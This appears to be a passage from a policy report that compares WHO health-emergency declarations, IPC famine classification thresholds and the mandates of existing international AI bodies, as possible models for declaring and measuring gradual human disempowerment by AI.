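In May 2026 the Director-General declared a PHEIC before convening a committee. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) announced the declaration on 17 May, over outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. Three days later, in remarks published by WHO (2026), the Director-General said that no predecessor had ever done this, and cited the need for urgent action. The Director-General had first consulted the health ministers of both countries. The Regulations seem to allow this, because when the affected states agree, the committee's next task is to advise on recommendations. This makes the experts a weaker check than they first appear.

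### What a declaration sets in motion

Once there is a PHEIC, the Director-General must issue temporary recommendations. These can cover travellers, baggage, cargo and goods. For example, they might advise an affected country to screen passengers at its airports and other countries to keep their borders open. They expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them, for up to three months at a time. In the Ebola emergency, WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee regarding the epidemic of Ebola* (2026) set out the first recommendations on 22 May. The committee met again on 18 August, four days before those recommendations would have expired (WHO, *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee on the epidemic of Ebola*, 2026). WHO (2026) updated them in late November after another meeting.

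Once an emergency is declared, WHO must also coordinate the international response, assess which vaccines and medicines countries need, and work to remove barriers to fair access. It may share information with other states that it had been keeping confidential. Other organisations use the declaration as a signal to start their own work. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *Day Zero* (2026) treated 17 May as the start of its "100 Days Mission" against this strain of Ebola.

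But a declaration can't make states do much. The Regulations define temporary recommendations as non-binding advice. A government can ignore them, or go further and close its border if the closure has a scientific basis and a less restrictive measure wouldn't work as well. If the closure holds up travellers or goods for more than 24 hours, the government must explain its reasons to WHO, which can ask it to reconsider. The Regulations don't provide for fines. The 2024 amendments set up a committee of states to help with implementation, but it has to work in a "non-punitive" manner. States face arbitration only if they have accepted it.

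Meanwhile, the affected country may suffer serious harm. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, and within days many governments had banned flights from southern Africa. A country that expects this treatment has a reason to report late. Any body that relied on governments for honest figures about their own failings would have the same problem.

### The pandemic emergency

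The 2024 amendments created a higher tier, the pandemic emergency. They took effect on 19 September 2025 for most states, though the United States had rejected them. A pandemic emergency is a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that meets four further conditions:

- it is spreading widely to and within several states;
- it is overwhelming their health systems;
- it is causing substantial social or economic disruption;
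- it calls for rapid, fair and closer international coordination involving whole governments and societies.

For each of the first three conditions, a high risk is enough, so the Director-General need not wait for hospitals to fill.

| | Notification | PHEIC | Pandemic emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The affected country's government | The Director-General | The Director-General |
| Must the event threaten other countries? | No | Yes | Yes |
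| Must it be extraordinary? | No, if two other answers are yes | Yes | Yes |
| Must a communicable disease cause it? | No | No | Yes |
| Main consequence | WHO receives information | Temporary recommendations | Temporary recommendations |

The last row is disappointing because the new tier signals greater alarm but adds almost no powers under the Regulations. A separate pandemic agreement, which WHO's members adopted in 2025, would reserve part of vaccine production for WHO to distribute in a pandemic emergency, but governments are still negotiating the terms. The Director-General found in May 2026 that the Ebola epidemic did not qualify as a pandemic emergency.

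### Polio, an emergency since 2014

Two PHEICs were in force in late 2026, for Ebola and for polio. Most of the others ended within two years.

| Emergency | Declared | Ended | Full months |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | April 2009 | August 2010 | 15 |
| Polio | May 2014 | In force | 151 by early December 2026 |
| Ebola, West Africa | August 2014 | March 2016 | 19 |
| Zika | February 2016 | November 2016 | 9 |
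| Ebola, DR Congo | July 2019 | June 2020 | 11 |
| COVID-19 | January 2020 | May 2023 | 39 |
| Mpox | July 2022 | May 2023 | 9 |
| Mpox | August 2024 | September 2025 | 12 |
| Ebola, DR Congo and Uganda | May 2026 | In force | 6 by early December 2026 |

Polio is the best precedent for declaring an emergency over a long-running condition, since it has paralysed people for thousands of years. But WHO's declaration of 5 May 2014 concerned the international spread of poliovirus that year, according to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Public Health Emergency Status*, rather than polio itself. The virus had recently crossed from Pakistan, Syria and Cameroon into neighbouring countries. Vaccination had cut wild polio from an estimated 350,000 cases in 1988 to 416 in 2013, so the new spread threatened to undo a near-eradication. A few exported infections would have gone unnoticed in 1988,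 but they were extraordinary now that there were so few cases.

So a long-running condition can qualify if something about it has recently changed and there is a baseline that makes the change obvious. It is less clear that a condition should remain an emergency for twelve years, as polio has. Under the Regulations, temporary recommendations may not continue past the second annual World Health Assembly after the declaration. On a plain reading, those for polio should have lapsed in May 2015, but the Director-General was still extending them in May 2026.

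There is little direct research on how these renewals have affected the signal, but it is clearly weak. Polio was a PHEIC in both 2019 and 2021, although recorded cases of wild polio fell from 176 to 6 worldwide, so the declaration alone gave no indication of the change. Those figures exclude outbreaks of vaccine-derived polio, which the emergency also covers, so there may have been good reason to continue it. *Wild Poliovirus Transmission Persists in Afghanistan and Pakistan* (Bukhari, 2026) reports that the emergency continued in February 2026 despite a further fall in cases, because WHO still considered progress fragile.

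The useful information is now in the details of each country's polio status. *Polio*, from TravelHealthPro, a British service for travellers and their doctors, lists 21 countries and territories whose status changed after the committee's 46th meeting, in September 2026. The committee has criteria for deciding when a country is no longer infected, and it then monitors that country for another 12 months. A doctor can use the list to decide which travellers need a booster, whether or not WHO calls polio an emergency.

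The polio PHEIC also no longer moves at the pace of an emergency. The committee met in May 2026, but TravelHealthPro dates the committee's statement to 25 August. In practice, the PHEIC has become a periodic review that issues recommendations, and quite a good one. The committee has acknowledged concerns about how long the emergency has lasted, but ending it would also carry a risk, since governments and donors might take that as permission to stop paying for vaccination.

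The Regulations offer an alternative for lasting problems, called standing recommendations. These are also non-binding, but they are meant for routine use against "specific, ongoing public health risks". The Director-General can issue them without an emergency, after taking advice from a different group of experts, the Review Committee, and must then submit them to the next World Health Assembly. WHO used them for COVID-19 and mpox when it ended those emergencies in 2023. Campaigners against slow harms have mostly asked for a PHEIC instead, presumably because it attracts far more attention.

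### Antimicrobial resistance

In 2011 Didier Wernli and colleagues argued in *PLoS Medicine* that the Regulations apply to some cases of antimicrobial resistance, in which microbes evolve to survive the drugs that used to kill them. Doctors had recently found NDM-1, a gene that protects common bacteria against nearly all antibiotics, in patients who had travelled between South Asia and Britain.

The text firmly supports the argument. The guidance on the four questions lists treatment failure due to "new or emerging antibiotic resistance" as an example of a serious impact. Resistant bacteria also travel with their hosts. The answer could therefore be yes to three of the four questions (serious, unusual and likely to spread) for a newly resistant strain that appears in several countries, and no single country can contain such a strain.

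Adam Kamradt-Scott argued against the proposal in a response in the same journal, and WHO has never declared a PHEIC over antimicrobial resistance. A low death toll can't be the reason, because researchers estimate that resistant bacteria directly caused 1.27 million deaths in 2019, more than a hundred times as many as the West African Ebola epidemic caused in over two years.

WHO would have difficulty declaring an emergency over antibiotic resistance as a whole because it isn't an event. Resistance has been growing since doctors began using antibiotics and will continue for as long as they use them, so it has no starting date and the Director-General could never determine that it had ended. WHO could declare an emergency over an outbreak of one new resistant strain, which has a date, a place and a possible end, but the overuse of antibiotics that produced the strain would continue after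 the outbreak was over.

Governments chose other tools to address antimicrobial resistance. The World Health Assembly adopted a global action plan in 2015, and the UN General Assembly held high-level meetings in 2016 and 2024. At the 2024 meeting, governments set a target of reducing deaths from bacterial resistance by 10% by 2030 and asked for an independent scientific panel. A target and a panel suit a slow problem better than advice that expires after three months, although neither can compel governments to act.

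### Climate change

In October 2023, more than 200 health journals published a joint editorial that described climate change and the loss of nature as one crisis and asked WHO to declare it a global health emergency by the World Health Assembly of May 2024. According to the editorial, a public health emergency of international concern must be serious, sudden, unusual or unexpected, have implications beyond one country's borders, and may need immediate international action. The editors conceded that the crisis was neither sudden nor unexpected, but thought it was serious and unusual enough to qualify.

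These conditions match an explanation that WHO has given to the public, but they leave out the hardest part of the legal definition, which is that the risk to other states must come through the international spread of disease. A heatwave can kill thousands of people in Spain without making anyone in Norway ill. Greenhouse gases do cross borders, but they aren't a disease. The editors could reply that warming lets dengue-carrying mosquitoes live in new countries. WHO could treat a large dengue outbreak in one of those countries as an event, but it would then be declaring an emergency over dengue rather than warming.

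There are also practical obstacles. The Director-General has to consult the states where the event is occurring, which in this case means every state. Temporary recommendations cover travellers and goods and aim to stop disease from spreading, so they could do very little about power stations.

The World Health Assembly of May 2024 adopted a resolution on climate change and health, but the Director-General did not declare an emergency. Health groups have since repeated the call for a declaration. The original call may still have been worth making, since the editorial reached the readers of 200 journals. A declaration would probably have brought more attention for a few weeks, after which WHO would have had to decide every three months whether climate change was still an emergency.

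### Government decisions as an emergency

By 2026 there was also an argument that policy decisions by the United States met the PHEIC criteria. The argument is clearest for cuts to vaccination and disease surveillance. Ending such a programme is an occurrence that creates a potential for disease. The diseases it prevented can cross borders, and other countries would have to coordinate to replace it. The definition of disease applies "irrespective of origin or source", so it includes disease that results from budget cuts.

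A policy decision that causes disease fits the definition better than climate change does, because the decision has a date and the disease can spread. The Director-General would have to consult the government responsible, but could declare an emergency even if that government disagreed. However, the recommendations could only propose measures such as vaccinating travellers, not the return of any money the policy had withdrawn. The United States left WHO in January 2026, so it would have even less reason to follow the recommendations. WHO has made no such declaration. If it did, other governments would probably ask for declarations against their rivals' policies, and the alert would lose the reputation for neutrality that it depends on.

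Gradual disempowerment would raise the same difficulty, because it would consist largely of lawful decisions by governments and companies, each with its own reasons.

### Complaints about a yes-or-no alert

Even for outbreaks, experts have criticised the PHEIC as slow, opaque and political. WHO's office in Guinea reported Ebola in March 2014, but the Director-General did not declare a PHEIC until August, after the virus had reached several more countries. The epidemic killed more than 11,000 people. In 2019, an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo spread to Uganda, and the committee advised against a declaration for the third time. Its acting chair said a declaration would bring little benefit and might do harm. That is a sensible concern, but the definition of a PHEIC does not depend on whether declaring one would help. A month later, the committee advised in favour of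 a declaration.

In *The when is less important than the what*, Fan, Cash and colleagues (2023) object that an alert with only two settings leaves the public to either ignore an outbreak or panic about it. They want WHO to publish a graded epidemic scale, modelled on the scales for hurricanes and earthquakes. It would account for how a disease spreads, whether people without symptoms can pass it on, and how uncertain the evidence is. Different levels could trigger different responses, including the release of emergency funds, and the level could rise or fall as new information arrived.

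A scale like this would have helped with polio, since the level could have changed between 2019 and 2021. It would also make it easier to announce a modest concern. But the comparison with hurricanes makes grading epidemics look easier than it is. The Saffir-Simpson scale classifies a storm by its wind speed, which instruments can measure, whereas early in an epidemic nobody knows how fast the disease is spreading or how often it kills. Wind speed is also an incomplete measure of danger. Hurricane Florence had weakened to category 1, the lowest, when it reached North Carolina in 2018, but its rain, which the scale ignores, caused record floods. A five-level scale would also give governments four boundaries to argue over, instead of the single one for a PHEIC. Fan and colleagues accept that tiered systems are imperfect, but they don't propose any cut-offs.

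The 2024 amendments partly answered the complaint that WHO could only declare an emergency or not, by adding a tier above the PHEIC. Negotiators discussed but left out an early alert below the PHEIC, which would have been more useful for slow problems. The amendments did more to reduce secrecy. WHO must now give states the evidence behind its recommendations, along with the committee's membership and views, and then make this information public, though the committee's deliberations remain private.

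Other organisations have responded by creating alerts of their own. On 13 August 2024 the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's health agency, declared mpox a "Public Health Emergency of Continental Security". WHO declared its PHEIC the next day. Africa CDC gained this power in 2022, partly because of anger over how slowly the world had responded to Ebola in West Africa and how few COVID-19 vaccines had reached the continent.

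The African declaration may have pushed WHO to act sooner, although WHO's committee was already due to meet. The legal basis for the African declaration was weak. The African agency's statute doesn't define this kind of emergency or give criteria for one, so its group of twenty advisers wrote the criteria themselves, in nine areas ranging from the severity of the disease to public fear. They recommended a declaration, and the agency made it a day later. If advisers can write the criteria in the middle of a crisis, the next group can rewrite them. The two declarations might also have produced rival responses, but by September the agencies had agreed on a joint plan with one budget.

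### What a similar procedure would need

The PHEIC depends on five elements, and a body declaring an emergency over another kind of harm would need its own version of each.

WHO's definition of a health emergency is broad, but it still requires an event at a particular time and place. Polio qualified because the virus had crossed particular borders, while antimicrobial resistance and climate change did not because they were trends. A similar declaration for gradual AI disempowerment would also need an event. One way to meet this requirement is to set a numerical threshold in advance and treat crossing it as the event, as famine analysts do with death rates and malnutrition.

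A declaration would require a risk to other countries through a mechanism that the rules name. For WHO, that mechanism is the spread of disease. Without a named mechanism, a government could fairly reply that how it runs its courts or benefits offices is its own affair.

Coordinated action must be able to help. A PHEIC only has to "potentially require" such action, which is a low bar, but the climate proposal shows that a declaration achieves little when the available recommendations don't fit the problem. The drafters of a new procedure would do well to write the recommendations first, then decide what finding would justify them.

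The adviser should be a group of experts with published criteria, preferably formed before the crisis. WHO's committee draws on a standing roster, but the Director-General picks the members for each event and may declare an emergency without them. A slow harm lacks the urgency that might justify skipping the experts' advice.

Finally, someone must have the authority to decide even when the affected state objects. The Director-General has this authority because 196 states agreed to the Regulations, probably in part because the recommendations don't bind them. States would have been less willing to agree to a body with stronger powers.

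These elements are enough to make a declaration, but WHO also depends on governments that have a duty to report and on a rule for deciding when an emergency is over. The polio emergency has criteria for ending it in each country but no fixed number for the world. For a harm that might take decades to reverse, the rule for ending the emergency could be harder to write than the rule for declaring it.

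## Famine classification by numerical thresholds

Famine analysts decide when a famine has begun and when it has ended by comparing measurements with fixed thresholds. They use the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), which UN agencies and aid organisations run together. The IPC began in Somalia in 2004, and more than 30 countries now use it. Hunger usually worsens by degrees, as gradual disempowerment would, and analysts can use the IPC to track it without waiting for the kind of event that a WHO health emergency requires.

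### Five phases and three thresholds

Analysts put households into five phases, then give the whole area the worst phase that at least 20% of its households have reached. If 15% of households are in Phase 4 and 12% are in Phase 5, then 27% are in Phase 4 or worse, so the area is in Phase 4. An explainer from USAID (2022), then the US government's aid agency, gives the rates of malnutrition and death that analysts expect in the higher phases.

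| Phase | Condition of households | Children acutely malnourished | Deaths per 10,000 people a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Minimal | Can meet their basic needs | Below 5% | Below 1 |
| 2. Stressed | Have just enough food but must give up other essentials | 5–10% | Below 1 |
| 3. Crisis | Go short of food, or sell what they live on to avoid it | 10–15% | Below 1 |
| 4. Emergency | Have large gaps in their diet, or have sold almost everything | 15–30% | 1–2 |
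| 5. Famine | Have almost no food and no way left to get it | 30% or more | 2 or more |

The rules for the top phase are stricter. A single household can be in Phase 5, which the IPC calls "Catastrophe", but an area is in famine only if it reaches three thresholds:

- at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food;
- at least 30% of young children are acutely malnourished, judging by their weight for their height, or at least 15% are, judging by the circumference of their upper arms, with evidence that the causes are rapidly getting worse;
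- at least 2 in every 10,000 people, or 4 in every 10,000 children under five, die each day from causes other than injury.

In a town of 100,000 people, the death threshold means 20 deaths a day.

War often makes one of these impossible to measure, so the IPC has two grades of finding. "Famine with solid evidence" requires clear evidence that an area has reached all three thresholds. "Famine with reasonable evidence" requires clear evidence for two, plus the analysts' reasonable judgement that the area has probably reached the third. The IPC also publishes a "risk of famine" warning for places that could fall into famine in a realistic worst case. The warning doesn't change an area's phase.

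### Who makes the finding

The Famine Review Committee, a small group of independent specialists, examines the evidence from a country's analysts and decides whether their classification is plausible. According to an IPC fact sheet (2024), a review can start when the country's analysts find a famine, when they can't agree on whether there is one, when the IPC's central staff are concerned, or when a partner organisation requests a review. A government that takes part in the analysis therefore can't block a review by withholding its agreement.

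Nobody is formally responsible for declaring a famine. According to the fact sheet, the IPC only classifies, and governments and international agencies make any declaration. In practice, newspapers treat the committee's finding as the declaration. But no rule attaches consequences to the finding, so it doesn't oblige anyone to send food, open a border or stop fighting. It doesn't even trigger non-binding recommendations like those WHO issues.

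Before 2025, the IPC had confirmed four famines: in Somalia in 2011, in South Sudan in 2017 and 2020, and in a camp for displaced people in Sudan in 2024.

### Gaza, August 2025

The committee reviewed the Gaza Strip five times from December 2023 and found famine only in the fifth review. *Conclusions and Recommendations* (2025), published on 22 August, reported famine with reasonable evidence in Gaza Governorate, the area around Gaza City. The country analysts had put the governorate in "at least" Phase 4 and left the committee to assess the evidence on deaths. Further south, in Deir al-Balah, 25% of households were in Phase 5, but only about 9% of children were malnourished by arm circumference, so the area stayed in Phase 4.

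Israel rejected the finding. Its fullest reply is *Politics Disguised as Science* (2025), by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs and COGAT, the Israeli body that manages the entry of aid into Gaza.

| Threshold | The committee's evidence | Israel's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of households with an extreme lack of food | 36% reported very severe hunger in a July phone survey | Another July survey found 12% |
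| 15% of children malnourished, by arm measurement | Screening results above 15%, doubling about every four weeks | The full July data gave 12.2%, and the threshold should have been about 23% |
| 2 deaths per 10,000 people a day | No direct evidence, so the committee inferred them | Reported deaths were far below the threshold |

The argument over the 15% figure shows how much judgement a numerical threshold can involve. Nobody had weighed and measured a representative sample of children in Gaza, so the committee had to estimate how arm measurements there related to weight for height. It used nine surveys from elsewhere in the Middle East, in which the median malnutrition rate by weight for height was 1.9 times the median rate by arm measurement. Dividing 30% by 1.9 gives about 16%, close to the IPC's standard 15%. Israel calculated a ratio of 1.3 from the same research, which gives 23%.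 If 16% of children are malnourished by arm measurement, this is equivalent to 30% by weight for height using the committee's ratio, which is in the famine range, but 21% using Israel's, which is well within Phase 4.

The committee replied in December 2025 with *Additional Considerations from the Famine Review Committee Relating to Gaza Analyses*. It acknowledged that different ways of calculating the ratio give somewhat different answers, but pointed out that it had used 15% in all five of its Gaza reviews and had found famine-level malnutrition in only one. It also thought the screening data probably understated malnutrition, because many of the children were receiving extra food and the screeners usually left out those already in treatment. Israel thinks the data overstate it, because sick and hungry children are more likely to turn up at a clinic. Both effects are real, and only a proper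 survey could show which was larger.

Israel's objection about deaths is harder to answer. Israel calculated that famine in Gaza City alone should have killed 100 to 200 people a day. In mid-August, Gaza's health ministry attributed about six deaths a day to malnutrition across the whole Strip. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the threshold includes deaths from diarrhoea or untreated diabetes that the ministry would not have attributed to hunger. The committee also noted that many people were dying at home, where no one counted them. Even so, it had to assume that the true toll was many times the reported one, and it conceded that no survey covered the six weeks in question. The rules allow this kind of inference, but it was the weakest part of the finding.

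One reply to Israel, quoted by the BBC, was that Israel prevents aid workers from collecting data and then complains about the data's quality. Aid organisations had planned a full household survey during the early 2025 ceasefire, but the fighting resumed before they could carry it out. The committee did make one avoidable mistake. According to the Israeli critique, it admitted a week after publication that the malnutrition figures in its annex were not the ones it had used. Any body that makes a contested finding should publish the exact data behind it on the same day.

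The finding had little immediate effect on the war. Axios' *Famine in Gaza confirmed by hunger monitor for first time* (2025) reported that Israel's prime minister had the day before approved a detailed plan to occupy Gaza City. A ceasefire followed in October, more food came in, and by December the IPC no longer classified any part of Gaza as in famine, though it still saw a risk.

In its December statement, the committee described a cycle that had repeated throughout the war. Restrictions on supplies raised malnutrition, the IPC issued a warning, more supplies came in, malnutrition eased slightly, and after a few months the restrictions returned. This cycle makes the IPC's forecasts hard to judge. According to CSIS's *Tracking Gaza's Descent into Famine*, the IPC warned in March 2024 that famine was "imminent" in Gaza. Israel cites the fact that the predicted deaths did not occur as proof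 of bad analysis. The committee argues that a warning has worked if people act on it and prevent the famine. That is reasonable, but it could excuse any failed forecast unless someone checks that the extra food arrived after the warning and because of it.

### El Fasher and Kadugli, November 2025

IPC's *Sudan* (2025) reports that on 3 November 2025 the committee confirmed famine with reasonable evidence in two besieged towns, El Fasher in North Darfur and Kadugli in South Kordofan. Sudan's government had suspended its participation in the IPC in December 2024, accusing it of unreliable reporting. The IPC's global staff therefore ran the analysis remotely with 35 experts and used special rules for places that aid workers can hardly reach.

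In El Fasher, 87% of households had no food at home, and 57% had gone whole days without eating. Some people were eating the residue left after pressing peanuts for oil. UNICEF's *Famine conditions confirmed in Sudan's Al Fasher and Kadugli* (2025) put malnutrition at between 38% and 75% in El Fasher and at 29% in Kadugli. Some of the information came from people who had escaped. Doctors Without Borders (2025) found that more than 70% of the young children who reached the town of Tawila in the week after El Fasher fell were acutely malnourished, a figure that excludes children who were too weak to travel.

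The analysts had also classified the Western Nuba Mountains as in famine, but the committee lowered this to Phase 4. It thought conditions in the besieged town of Dilling might be as bad as in Kadugli but had too little data to classify the town. FEWS NET, a famine early-warning network that the US government founded, made its own assessment in *Famine (IPC Phase 5) is underway in Al-Fasher and Kadugli* (2025) and described famine in Dilling as possible.

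The finding was partly out of date when it came out, because it described conditions in September and the Rapid Support Forces, the militia besieging El Fasher, had captured the town on 26 October. The IPC called for a ceasefire and open access for aid, but the war continued.

### Warnings in 2026

Early in 2026 the IPC warned that two more places in North Darfur had passed the malnutrition threshold for famine. According to ReliefWeb's *Sudan*, surveys in December had found 52.9% of young children acutely malnourished in Um Baru, and the United Nations' *Child malnutrition soars to catastrophic levels in Sudan* gives about 34% for Kernoi. The IPC's warning was an alert rather than a famine finding because it rested on only one of the three thresholds. In May, WFP's *Risk of Famine persists* (2026) reported that 19.5 million people in Sudan were in Phase 3 or worse. In October the IPC issued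 another alert about a growing risk of famine in Darfur and Kordofan, where drought had added to the effects of the war (allAfrica, 2026).

Repeated review can also show improvement. In September 2026 the IPC found a risk of famine among displaced people around Baidoa in Somalia, and in November it found that the risk was receding, according to IPC's *Somalia* (2026). An IPC phase can change with each new analysis, unlike the long-running polio emergency.

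### Missing data and late confirmation

Data are usually poorest where hunger is worst, because fighting that blocks food also keeps surveyors out. In August 2025 the committee judged that conditions in North Gaza were as bad as in Gaza Governorate, or worse, but left North Gaza unclassified for lack of evidence. A map of confirmed famines would therefore have shown famine in Gaza Governorate but not in North Gaza.

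Gaps like this also distort national totals. The IPC expected 207,000 people in Sudan to be in Phase 5 from October 2025 to January 2026, and 146,000 from February to May. It warned that this apparent improvement came mainly from leaving out areas with 841,000 people, including El Fasher and Kadugli, because it could not predict conditions there. FEWS NET (2025) also left El Fasher unclassified for February to May because it was unsure whether even 10,000 people would remain. The "reasonable evidence" grade helps when analysts lack one of the three measurements, but not in a town like Dilling. An army that wants to avoid a famine finding therefore has a reason to keep surveyors out.

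The other weakness is that, by definition, an area can't reach the death threshold until people are dying in large numbers. The IPC acknowledges in its fact sheet that "many people will have died by the time a famine is declared". In Somalia in 2011, about half of the roughly 260,000 deaths came before the declaration, according to a later estimate. The review also takes time. The Gaza analysis covered conditions from 1 July, and the finding came out on 22 August. A city of 500,000 people at the death threshold would lose about 5,000 of them in those seven weeks.

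An area can also suffer terribly without reaching Phase 5. At 1.5 deaths per 10,000 people a day, within the Phase 4 range, a district would lose more than 5% of its population in a year. The lower phases exist so that governments and donors can act sooner, but they attract much less attention. In September 2025, 6.3 million people in Sudan were in Phase 4 and 375,000 in Phase 5, and food aid was reaching 21% of those who needed it.

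### Why numbers work for famine

The IPC can use fixed thresholds partly because everyone agrees that mass starvation is a harm. Even Israel, which argued that Gaza had not reached the thresholds, did not argue that famine would have been acceptable. There is no such agreement about gradual disempowerment. Davidson, for example, would welcome some of the delegation that Kulveit and colleagues fear. Absolute disempowerment is the closest to an agreed harm, because few people would defend it. But a threshold set there, like the famine death rate, might be confirmed only when it was too late to do anything.

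Famine analysts also had decades of measurements to draw on. Nutritionists had weighed and measured children in the same way in many countries, so a malnutrition rate of 30% in Darfur means much the same as 30% in Somalia. For gradual disempowerment, labour's share of income has a comparable record, but there is hardly any past data for the measures that most directly track human control.

The most important advantage is that researchers know how hunger kills. A starving body uses up its fat and muscle, then tissue that it needs to survive, and infections such as measles become deadly. Earlier famines showed roughly how many deaths to expect at a given level of malnutrition. The committee used this knowledge to infer deaths in Gaza that nobody had counted, and its critics could dispute the size of malnutrition's effect on deaths but not its existence.

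There is a theory of how the parts of gradual disempowerment reinforce one another, and some evidence about individual steps, such as the drop in unaided detection among the Polish doctors, but there are no past cases of a society going through the whole process. If auditors found that a country's officials caught only 20% of planted errors, they would have good reason to worry about those officials' offices, but could not infer how close the country's people were to losing control of their government.

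## What existing international AI bodies may review and declare

No international body has the power to declare an AI emergency, whether sudden or gradual. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which published its first findings in July 2026, is the nearest AI counterpart to the IPC's famine committee. It can report on human influence every year, but it can't require anyone to supply data, and its findings have no legal consequences.

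### The UN panel's mandate

The panel's legal basis is UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The resolution provides for 40 experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or affiliation, and all must disclose conflicts of interest.

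Each year the panel produces one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report, along with any thematic briefs it considers necessary. Its co-chairs can also update the Assembly up to twice a year. A periodic review needs a regular schedule, but it also needs to use the same indicators each time, which the resolution doesn't require. If the panel examined wages in one report and court rulings in the next, readers couldn't compare the two reports to tell whether anything had got worse.

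A more serious limitation is the panel's mandate, which is to synthesise and analyse existing research. If no government has tested how many planted errors its officials catch, the panel can point out the gap but has no mandate to run the tests. It probably couldn't afford them either, since its secretariat has to work within existing UN resources and voluntary contributions. The panel may consult outside experts informally, but it has no right to demand records from a government or a company.

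The ban on prescribing policy is less of an obstacle. The panel could state as fact that officials caught 20% of planted errors, below a threshold of 50%, without recommending that the government suspend the software. Choosing the threshold is harder, because it requires a judgement about how much error is acceptable. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought it would politicise the panel's evidence. The panel would face the same objection if it chose its own thresholds, so governments would probably have to choose them.

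The resolution also limits the panel to non-military AI. The panel could therefore examine a system that ranks asylum claims for a civilian agency but not one that ranks targets for an army, even if both used the same model. This is a large gap because Kulveit and colleagues think governments serve their people partly because they need soldiers, and the panel could not report on an army replacing its soldiers with machines.

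### What the panel found about measurement

The United Nations panel's July report is preliminary, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). The panel finds that nobody has yet made human oversight a measurable requirement, with concrete expectations for intervention, reversibility and accountability. It adds that having a human reviewer, even at every step, doesn't necessarily improve outcomes. It favours assigning people to tasks that involve high uncertainty, context or ethical judgement, or that automated tools can't yet verify.

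The panel calls for measurable oversight but doesn't propose a way to measure it. Planted-error tests could measure intervention, and withdrawal tests could measure reversibility. The panel also wants evaluators to examine a deployed system together with its tools, users and environment, which supports auditing a benefits office as well as the model it uses.

On autonomy, the panel concludes that existing evidence consists of snapshots, such as engagement figures and case studies, and does not capture "the cumulative trajectory". It says that little is understood about how individual conversations lead to effects on civic participation and social cohesion. Sharma and colleagues' study of one week of Claude conversations is also a snapshot.

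The chapter that covers autonomy doesn't propose a way to measure it. Most of the chapter concerns neglected languages, children's safety, and chatbots used for therapy or companionship. The panel reports that at least 24% of American adults use chatbots this way, but this adoption figure doesn't distinguish someone who uses a chatbot between appointments from someone who has stopped seeing friends. The chapter also maps the availability of AI models and data in each country's main languages, but a country could improve on that measure while its people became more dependent on AI.

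The economics chapter comes closer to a plan. The panel warns that AI's effects will remain hard to measure unless countries update their statistical systems and AI developers give statisticians more access. It wants countries to track productivity, jobs, wages, trade, firm performance and distribution, while protecting privacy and keeping costs down. The list does not include AI's share of decisions, although a statistical office with better access could track that too. Developers would also need a common method for analysing usage data without exposing users, because the panel finds no shared standard for doing so.

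The chapter includes something like a tipping point. In one full-automation scenario, output rises roughly tenfold, but labour's share of income falls from around 60% towards zero once machines do more than about 80% of tasks. If, for example, output rose from 100 to 1,000 while labour's share fell from 60% to 3%, total wages would fall from 60 to 30.

Adopting 80% as a threshold would be a mistake. The figure comes from a single scenario, and the panel's economic forecasts span an order of magnitude. Current evidence is also mixed. The panel cites a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among young American workers in occupations exposed to AI, but effects close to zero in Denmark. No country measures the share of all tasks that machines do, so nobody would know when the economy had reached 80%.

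### The International AI Safety Report

An older assessment covers some of the same topics. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) continues a series that began after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisers. The countries it lists include China but not the United States. Its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is also one of the UN panel's two co-chairs.

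The report classes risks to human autonomy and labour market effects as systemic risks, and loss of control as a risk from malfunctions. Gradual disempowerment fits awkwardly into this scheme because it could end in a loss of control without any system malfunctioning. The writers must have known the argument, since they included Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the original paper, and Tom Davidson, one of its critics.

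Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope of their 2026 report to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the UN panel's broader work. But the panel's report is mainly about general-purpose AI. Software that has refused benefit claims for ten years could therefore receive little attention from either group, although it may have removed more human judgement than any new chatbot.

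The safety report helps explain why the data are so poor. AI developers know much more about their systems than outsiders do, and companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, as the harms of gradual disempowerment would be. Bengio and colleagues also warn that technical thresholds can become outdated. Some rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, but developers can now improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers. A threshold based on the number of decisions AI makes could fail similarly, since a company can lower the count by merging many small purchases into one.

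Like the UN panel, the International AI Safety Report avoids policy recommendations. It relies on published research and comments from reviewers, who include several AI companies, and nobody is required to provide unpublished data for it.

### The Global Dialogue

Resolution 79/325 also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days, open to every UN member state. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* puts attendance at more than 3,000 people, including over 60 ministers.

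Human oversight is among the topics that the resolution lists for discussion. But governments do not negotiate a decision at the Dialogue. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary. For 2026, UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives four areas of emerging agreement:

- AI holds great promise but has wide-ranging implications;
- countries differ greatly in their capacity to use and govern it;
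- human rights, especially children's, need protection throughout a system's life;
- no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

None of these would commit a government to measure how much influence its people keep.

The consultations before the meeting suggest why this was not a priority. Tanner and colleagues report that the consultations drew more than 1,500 written submissions, and that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Many governments are evidently more worried about having too little AI than too much. A health minister whose country has one radiologist per million people might consider a warning about deskilling a low priority but welcome help with testing AI before buying it. A review that offered such help would have a better chance of support.

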